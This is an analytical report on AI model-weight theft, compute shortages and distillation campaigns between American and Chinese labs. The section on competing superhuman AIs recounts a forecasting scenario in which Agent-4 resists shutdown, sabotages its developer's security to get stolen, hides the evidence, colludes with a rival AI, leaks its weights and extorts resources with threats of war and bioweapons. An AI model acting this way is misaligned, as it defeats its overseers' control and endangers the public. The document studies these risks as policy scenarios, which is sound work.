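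The government restores OpenBrain's lead by getting it more compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent's model has 150.

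Compute alone doesn't explain those last figures well. In August 2027 OpenBrain had twice DeepCent's compute and was two and a half times as fast. In February 2028 it has five times the compute, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%, but it is only a third faster. This may be partly because OpenBrain has had its new chips for just a few months, but the main reason seems to be that the two sides' models are now about equally good. By the scenario's numbers, a thief that stole the leader's newest model could stay close for a while even with a fifth of the chips, and would fall behind quickly only if the leader soon had a better model.

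Even in the slowdown ending, some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time in April 2028 to check whether Safer-4 is safe, and they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind. The model turns out to be safe in this ending. AI 2027 stresses that it doesn't recommend either course.

### When several American companies are level

AI 2027 has one clear American leader. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops that assumption because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. A participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote it with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In this scenario, two fictional companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and DeepCent is more than six months behind.

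China steals Agent-2 again, and this time DeepCent fine-tunes it for release as its own model, Deep-1. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to guard all three American companies, which accept new security requirements.

The theft has little effect on the race in America. None of the three companies can slow down without losing to its American competitors, which are only a month behind. In AI 2027, DeepCent's two-month gap was the main argument against a pause. In this scenario, it would be the second-best argument, after the competition between American companies. New methods also spread without theft. When OpenBrain teaches its model to reason in numbers instead of words, NeuroMorph soon does the same.

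Having several leaders makes it easier for the government to stop one of them. When the evidence against Agent-4 mounts in October, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, although officials know the US could lose the race with China as a result. Elaris has a model, Elara-3, that is nearly as good and looks more trustworthy, so the country can give up its best AI and still continue AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to fall back on Agent-3 and start again.

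In the autumn, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, and it wants somewhere to go with plenty of chips and a potential ally. Since it runs much of OpenBrain's security, it lets the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and hides the evidence. By then Deep-1 is running most of DeepCent's research. The two AIs agree to work together, and Agent-4 shares what it knows about algorithms. Within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

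This second theft differs from the first because a thief who steals an automated researcher late in the takeoff may get the algorithmic secrets along with the weights. Banerjee expected stolen weights to reveal few research insights beyond a model's architecture, which is reasonable for a model that humans designed. Agent-4, however, did much of OpenBrain's research itself and can explain it to anyone it wants to help.

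In early November China is ahead for the first time. Stealing the leader's best model can at most bring a thief level with the leader, but China passes the United States because the Americans have also switched off the original. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, and by early December the United States is narrowly ahead again. The Chinese lead lasts about a month, even though nobody noticed the theft and the stolen model was willing to help China.

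Chips also limit what everyone else can do with the weights. On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its own weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start to use it, though they know that the United States will still overtake them because it has so much more compute. Some of these countries demand that the United States stop developing AI, and Iran attacks one of Elaris's data centres with drones. The stolen copies never win the research race, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 use the threat of war and biological weapons to make the leader negotiate a settlement that gives them three-quarters of the resources in space.

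Kokotajlo says in a commentary that the upheaval and the treaty both seem a bit too fast, and the outcome a bit too optimistic. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also admits that the scenario corrects a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where Agent-4 doesn't resist being shut down.

### If the takeoff comes later

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times since April 2025. According to a note added to AI 2027 that November, 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when the scenario came out, but the authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone then moved earlier, from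 late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By mid-2026, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

A delay of a few months wouldn't change much, because the theft depends on what the AI can do, not the date. But the December 2025 forecasting model predicted later dates largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding is fully automated. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 about a month before that milestone, when Agent-2 triples the pace of research. If a real AI at that stage sped up research less, the thief would gain less, and a country with only one chance at a theft would have more reason to wait.

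The mid-2026 forecast also accounts for the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This makes the takeoff somewhat slower. It should also slow a thief with few chips more than the leader, since each round of training would take the thief longer.

The thief would benefit if the intelligence explosion came several years later. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, or by the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. It says an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would leave China in a strong position. One of the three forecasters behind the mid-2026 update gives a 40% chance that AI will not have fully automated coding by January 2030. A country that stole the leading model in 2033 might have enough chips to keep up with the model's owner.

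## Ord's inference-scaling argument: stolen weights that are costly to run

DeepCent falls behind in AI 2027 even though it can run its stolen model efficiently. Toby Ord raises the more basic problem that a thief might not be able to afford to run the model on a useful scale.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) starts from two developments of late 2024. Reports from leading laboratories suggested that training runs much larger than GPT-4's brought only modest gains, perhaps because good text was running out. OpenAI's o1 did better on hard mathematics problems when it had more compute to reason with before answering. Developers might therefore stop enlarging their training runs and use the extra chips for inference (running the finished model). By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training,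 the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

### What the theft saves

If training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, and developers improve their models by using a hundred times as much compute on each answer, stealing the weights saves a rival only the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run. Ord says this cost has been falling about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, the $78 million RAND cites for training GPT-4 would fall to about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. The rival would still have to pay for every answer. If it used the model as heavily as customers use today's leading models, running it would cost far more than the training it had avoided.

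Ord's appendix has a rough formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime:

total compute ≈ (N × D) + post-training + (d × N × I)

For a model like GPT-4, Ord takes the number of weights (N) as 10^12, the number of training tokens (D) as 10^13, and the number of tokens per answer (I) as 1,000. Leaving aside post-training (the further training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning), running the model has used as much compute as training it once the number of questions answered (d) reaches ten billion.

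If generating ten billion answers costs as much as training the model, a rival that wants that many answers halves its bill by stealing the weights. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, generating them costs a hundred times as much as training, and the theft saves only about 1%. A rival that wants just one answer saves nearly everything in both cases. Ord's argument therefore applies when the rival uses the model heavily and training runs have stopped growing. Post-training must also stay cheap, because the weights store its results too.

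Ord is more cautious in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He supposes that training levels off at about the level of GPT-5, omits the fourfold figure from the passage on theft, and says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights.

The fourfold fall was never the strongest part of the argument. Better chips and algorithms also make a model of a given ability cheaper to run, so the thief's running costs fall too. A rival also can't train more cheaply with algorithms it doesn't know about. Ord measures the saving in money, but a thief in the middle of a takeoff mainly wants to save time. In Levin's example, the stolen weights save 18 months, which could matter a great deal even if the training run would have cost little.

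If each copy of a model needs a hundred times the compute, both the leader and the thief can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the ratio between their AI workforces still depends on their chips. This makes a stolen automated researcher less useful, but it also slows the leader's own takeoff.

### A stolen workforce

AI 2027 gives figures for testing the argument on a thief that wants automated researchers. Suppose a rival stole Agent-3 and wanted the same workforce that OpenBrain, the leader, has in June 2027, when 250,000 copies use 6% of OpenBrain's compute. In this table, OpenBrain's total compute is 100 units.

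| | Leader | Thief with half the compute | Thief with a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Share needed to run 250,000 copies | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| Compute left for everything else | 94 | 44 | 14 |
| Compute left if each copy cost three times as much | 82 | 32 | 2 |

The larger thief can easily run the workforce. Afterward it has 47% as much compute left as the leader, down slightly from the 50% it started with. The smaller thief can also run all 250,000 copies, but its remaining 14 units must cover both training and experiments, while OpenBrain spends 25 on experiments alone. Both thieves therefore have much less compute than the leader for the experiments that limit the pace of research.

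The smaller thief probably wouldn't want so many copies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) keeps the share of compute the leader uses to run copies at 6% throughout 2027, because research labour is already abundant and more copies would take chips away from experiments. With 6% of its own compute, the smaller thief could run 50,000 copies and keep nearly 19 units for other work.

Dean also assumes that the leader has special chips for running models by then. Chips running a model have to read its weights from memory each time they produce a token, so memory speed limits how many copies they can serve. For the same processing power, the special chips Dean assumes read memory twice as fast as Nvidia's H100. A thief with only H100-like chips would need about 24% of its compute instead of 12%, or 60% instead of 30%.

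Ord's argument would be much stronger if each copy needed more compute to run. If each copy needed ten times as much, OpenBrain would use 60% of its compute on the workforce, and the larger thief couldn't match that workforce even with all its chips. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, OpenBrain couldn't run the workforce either.

On Dean's estimates, however, training takes far more compute than running the researchers. By his figures, OpenBrain has enough compute for about 1.15×10^29 operations in 2027. Running the researchers takes six per cent of that, or about 7×10^27 operations, a third of the 2×10^28 used to train Agent-2. Stealing Agent-2 would therefore save as much compute as the leader's research workforce uses in nearly three years. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would need all its chips for about ten months to do the same training. Dean calls his division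 of compute a best guess, but it would have to be far off for a thief interested only in research to need more compute to run the model than to train it.

### Inference that ends up in the weights

Ord's scenario assumes that training a model to reason at length costs comparatively little. If that training is expensive, a thief who copies the weights avoids a large expense. xAI's Grok 4 reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Ord puts its post-training at roughly 10^26 operations. He thinks the reinforcement learning did not improve the model much, perhaps because the method is extremely inefficient, and he takes the case as inconclusive support for his assumption.

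But inefficient training can also make theft more attractive. If a useful skill takes an enormous amount of trial and error to learn, a rival that copies the finished model avoids all of it. Dean expects post-training to take 90–95% of OpenBrain's training compute in 2027. In his forecast, pre-training nearly stops, as Ord supposed it might, but much of the compute goes into improving the weights in other ways.

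The weights also determine how much a model gains from longer reasoning. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Someone who stole a model like o3 would have to pay for the compute to run its long answers, but would also get the training that lets the model make good use of that compute.

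Developers can also spend inference compute during training, which Ord discusses at length. One way is to have a model use a lot of inference compute on mathematics or programming problems, check its solutions, and train the next model on the best ones. Another is iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gives a model extra compute to produce better answers, trains a new model to produce those answers without the extra compute, and repeats the process with the new model.

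AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search program to explore where they led. Further training taught the network to predict the results of the search. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with the search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Someone who copied the finished network would have had a professional-level player that cost little to run, but would have had to pay for the computing power to run the search to get the rest of its strength.

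Inference scaling would make the weights of a language model trained this way more valuable. In Dean's forecast, the leader uses 57% of its compute in early 2027 and 42% at the end of the year for training runs and generating training data, both of which contribute to the weights. Serving customers takes only 13–20%.

Ord warned that the method might stop working after a few rounds or need years of engineering. In October 2025 he added that he had become more doubtful about it because laboratories had not yet been seen to use it successfully on language models. AI 2027 assumes that the method works, and has OpenBrain use it to build Agent-3. Ord also points out that developers could use it to improve their best models without releasing them, and Banerjee thought these unreleased models were the most worth stealing.

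### Where the laboratories' compute goes

OpenAI's spending in 2024 fits Ord's argument fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI spent another $1 billion on research compute, a cost spread over several years. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took only about 10% of roughly $5 billion in research and development compute, or about $500 million. A rival that already knew OpenAI's methods could have saved that $500 million by stealing the weights, but running the models on OpenAI's scale would have cost more than three times as much.

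Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. Dean had guessed that experiments took 4% and training runs 40%. The difference matters because a rival that learns which methods work can reproduce a result for a fraction of what the leader spent finding it. The lessons from those experiments may have been worth more than the weights to a rival with enough chips and engineers.

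A Chinese thief might have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent 58% of its budget on research and development compute in the first half of 2025. According to Epoch AI, all compute, including inference for customers, made up 57–70% of spending at Z.ai, its Chinese competitor MiniMax, and Anthropic, so Z.ai can't have spent more than about 12% on serving customers. A company like that could use a stolen model mainly for research, without paying to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

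Evidence that training has levelled off is mixed. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought the total compute used to develop it was probably higher, and expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need a larger final run than GPT-4.5 did. Overall spending on compute is still growing, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures combine training, research and inference, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth a thief could avoid paying for.

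More recent evidence on inference points towards Ord's view. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month. Growth that fast can't last long, but it suggests that an automated research workforce could soon take more than the 6% in AI 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A thief may therefore have trouble renting the chips it lacks.

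OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's inference adds roughly 20% to the compute it uses, according to The Rundown AI. A thief that didn't monitor its copies of the stolen model could run about 20% more of them on the same chips, but might not notice when they misbehaved.

Ord's argument weakens as prices fall, at least for a model of fixed ability. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes plummeting compute costs to better chips and software, though usage is growing so fast that total spending still rises. Epoch AI finds that in under a year, open models that run on a personal computer match what only the best models could do before. Dean expects OpenBrain's most capable model to shrink from about 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, even as it becomes far more intelligent. A thief who could barely afford to run copies of a stolen model in January might be able to run them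 quite cheaply by December.

By then, however, the stolen model would be less valuable, because other developers would have caught up with it. A thief that wants to keep pace with the leader needs the model while it is new, when running it costs the most. Cheaper inference helps more if the thief can use the stolen model to find ways to cut the cost itself, or if it wants a fixed ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer system.

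### When a few copies are enough

Ord's revised version makes an important exception for thieves with a small number of difficult tasks, such as learning how to acquire chemical or biological weapons. They don't have to run the model for millions of customers, so even very long answers add little to their total bill. The formula in his appendix implies that a model could use trillions of tokens on one question before the cost became noticeable compared with the cost of training it.

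Prices for today's agents show the difference in scale. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or $3,000 each when set up more efficiently. Even at the higher price, a state could run 100 such agents for over seven months on the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency. Running 250,000 would cost $750 million to $3.25 billion a month. The top of that range is about what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. These are customer prices for much weaker agents than Agent-3, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would pay.

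A thief could therefore gain a dangerous ability but not enough research labour to catch up. A few thousand copies of Agent-2 would be plenty for hacking.

But inference scaling can also make theft unnecessary for such tasks. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times as much inference compute. Instead of stealing the leader's model, a small group might do better to download an open-weight model and let it reason for longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Stealing the newest weights would still help with problems that an older model can't solve however long it reasons, and Ord notes that current methods often reach a point where more compute stops helping.

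## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios: a rival that keeps close without stealing weights

Ord's small group can make do with a model that anyone may download. A state that wants to stay near the front can also avoid a break-in, by copying the leader's released models through the interface that customers use. This kind of copying is central to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The paper describes two futures, and nobody steals model weights in either.

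### Two versions of 2028

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. If an American laboratory makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

Which future arrives depends mainly on whether the American government closes two loopholes. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data they need but are short of compute and of the money to pay for it. They get round the shortage partly by smuggling in American chips that they can't legally buy, or by renting them in foreign data centres. They also distill American models and use those models as tools in their own research. The government stops most of this in the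 first future, but in the second it doesn't, and also relaxes the chip controls.

A laboratory that distills a model still needs chips to train its own model on the answers, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to make distillation less effective too. It also expects a lead in compute to compound, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

The paper leaves out weight theft, which would do the most damage in the future Anthropic prefers. In that future, a rival that copied the best American model would make up one or two years, compared with only a few months in the other. With so few chips, the rival would soon start to fall behind again, as DeepCent does in AI 2027, but the United States would have lost a lead that took years of chip controls to build. A government that followed Anthropic's advice on chips and distillation would therefore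 have more reason to protect the weights.

### What a copier gets

Stolen weights contain everything the model can do, including abilities the thief hasn't thought to test. A distilled copy learns only from the answers the copier collects, usually on chosen subjects such as programming. The copier also needs a fairly good model to start from and enough chips to train it.

The answers most useful to a copier include the model's reasoning, because the copier can then train on the steps as well as the result. Developers try to keep that reasoning hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested more than 12,000 requests meant to draw it out, then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that reasoning learned this way carries over to other subjects. A model distilled from a leading one can help with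 dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected answers hardly mention them. Distillation is still partial, but the copier gains abilities beyond the tasks it copied.

A customer runs a leading model on the leader's chips, so it doesn't have to find its own compute, as a thief would. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and to advance its research on model architecture. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for internal software development. Both companies would have got some of the research help that makes a leading model worth stealing. But the leader can cut off a customer, which it can't do to a rival that has stolen the weights.

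### One theft against many copies

A rival can distill again each time the leader releases a model. The three agencies say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from the much newer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says that Alibaba copied two successive versions of Claude Opus and used the results in three versions of its Qwen model.

A simple model shows how this differs from a single theft. Suppose that the leader releases a better model every four months and that the rival, working alone, makes progress half as fast. The rival then falls two months further behind in each cycle. If each round of copying closes a fixed share of the gap, the gap settles at the point where copying wins back exactly what the rival loses:

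gap just before each round = months lost per cycle ÷ share of the gap closed

The table gives the results in months of the leader's progress. The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation is this report's own.

| Share of the gap that each round closes | Gap just before a round | Gap just after |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 2.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Half | 4 months | 2 months |
| A quarter | 8 months | 6 months |
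| A tenth | 20 months | 18 months |
| None | Grows without limit | – |

A rival that steals the newest weights once and copies nothing afterwards starts level with the leader, but is four months behind after eight months and twelve months behind after two years. Even a rival whose copying closes only a quarter of the gap each time would be closer to the leader than the one that stole the weights from about the sixteenth month. As long as it keeps copying, it has little need for a one-time theft.

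The leader can break this cycle by keeping its best models to itself. Copying then brings the rival no further than the last public release. A rival that was four months behind when the releases stopped would be ten months behind a year later, so stealing the leader's weights would gain it ten months instead of four. Withholding models therefore makes their weights more valuable to the rival. OpenBrain is in this position in AI 2027, where it doesn't release Agent-2 and China steals the weights.

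Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the first half of this argument. It has found no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public, and all the distillation campaigns it has found were against models that anyone could buy. But a company that holds back its best model gives up the revenue from selling it, so it can't easily do this for long unless the model is useful enough in research to make up for the loss.

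### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April made a similar accusation against actors based mostly in China.

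Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter to two senators on 10 June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. So either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic discovered it, or the June count missed a large part of the campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

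Copying on this scale costs little compared with developing a leading model. If the average exchange yields 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the 151 million exchanges would contain about 755 billion tokens. Prices quoted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so the whole collection would cost about $15 million. Ord's GPT-4-like model learned from about thirteen times as many tokens. The collected answers would therefore be a cheap way to improve a model that Alibaba had already trained, but they couldn't replace the original training.

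The September advisory from the three agencies names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says it makes development much faster and cheaper. Anthropic blames seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, which the advisory doesn't name.

The advisory says that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but their dates would still be wrong. The list therefore can't show that distillation produced the original R1, the model that first persuaded many people that China was close behind.

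China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Martindale thinks direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but that it is harder to prevent a laboratory from buying other people's conversations with a model. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan will frighten Chinese laboratories.

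### How much distillation explains

The published evidence covers the scale of the copying much more than its effect, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copies improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

Anthropic's two futures give a rough estimate of how much distillation and access to chips together shorten the lead. If the lead of "a few months" in the second future means three, the lead in the first is 9 to 21 months longer. The paper doesn't divide this difference between the two causes, and it comes from a company that wants the government to act on both.

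Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, gave a more sceptical account to a House committee in April. He called the campaigns serious but said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. He noted that Chinese laboratories have published original work, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computing and memory a model needs to process text. He thinks they have probably kept close through efficiency, smuggled chips, foreign data centres, distillation and other factors.

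The performance of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, fits Chan's view fairly well. According to Willison, it scored 55 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. If Kimi's ability came only from copying Claude Fable 5, we wouldn't expect it to outscore that model's successor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's explanation that it gave the model substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor. But Moonshot could also have copied from several models with different strengths, so distillation could still have played a large role.

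The size of the gap also doesn't show whether a rival relies on copying. A rival that stays three months behind could be advancing as fast as the leader without copying, or be slower and copying all the time. The two cases would look different only if American companies blocked distillation, because the lag would then grow only if the rival had been relying on copying.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people answer this question. It competes with the companies it accuses, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute to Anthropic's plans to go public, since investors want to know whether the company can defend its lead. A crackdown would protect that lead if Chinese laboratories depend on copying, but Anthropic's business is less secure if they would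 have kept up anyway.

Its accusations also support policies it already favours. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic used the campaigns in its February announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China. In *2028*, Anthropic asks Congress to tighten those controls and to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. Just Security argues that the government has its own interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic's figures may still be right, and the agencies' advisory supports the general picture. But outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the figures, which is a good reason to give independent assessments like Chan's more weight on how much the copying matters.

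### China's shortage of chips

The evidence for a large gap in compute is stronger. *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

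Spending plans support the same conclusion. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion across three years. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

Chan and Anthropic disagree about what export controls will do in the long run. Chan says the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its development of domestic chips. Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more of it before 2023. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge American and allied ones. Their evidence is compatible, because Chinese firms can replace Nvidia at home while Nvidia's total output grows much faster than theirs. Anthropic's point matters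 more for a race between laboratories over two or three years, but Chan's matters more if the decisive period comes in the 2030s.

The shortage affects running models as well as training them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. Moonshot could let other organisations run the model on their own chips by publishing the weights. A state that stole an American model couldn't solve its shortage this way without giving the model to everyone else.

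China has more compute than its own factories could supply. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May.

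The government has since acted without waiting for that bill. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia chips. Most proposals against distillation would probably cause a smaller setback, though a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the harm.

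Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with roughly eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. AI 2027 assumed a ratio of five, which gave its leader one and a half to two times as much compute as the thief. If each country divided its compute as in AI 2027, a ratio of eleven would give the leader about three to four and a half times as much as the thief. This would be closer to Levin's example, where the thief has a fifth of the leader's compute.

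### Public gaps and hidden models

By December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days after a closed model an open-weight model reached the same score. On this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a similar figure. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

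These estimates depend partly on timing, because a rival looks closest just after its own release and furthest behind just after the leader's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index when it launched in October. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

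Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to track the gap over several years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. It says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. The gap in usefulness may therefore have shrunk more than the gap in scores.

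Even a perfect comparison of public models would not measure the lead that a theft could erase. A thief would want the leader's best model, which the leader may not have released, and would compare it with the best model of its own, which may also be secret. For a theft of the leader's newest model, the relevant gap is:

gap that theft closes = public gap + leader's unreleased progress − rival's unreleased progress

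Unreleased progress here means how many months a laboratory's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose the leader's best public model is three months ahead of the rival's. If the leader has six months of unreleased progress and the rival has one, a theft would close a gap of eight months. If the leader has one month and the rival has three, it would close a gap of one month.

There are signs of hidden progress on both sides. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so comparing generally available models would have understated the American lead. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed. If so, the best open-weight model no longer shows China's full progress.

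The public gap in cyber capabilities may make the rival look weaker than it is. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, before publishing the weights. Moonshot could have kept a more capable version for itself. This can't explain Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, which came out about a week before the model did, but it could distort later estimates. A state with access to the more capable version would gain less from stealing an American model than the public gap suggests.
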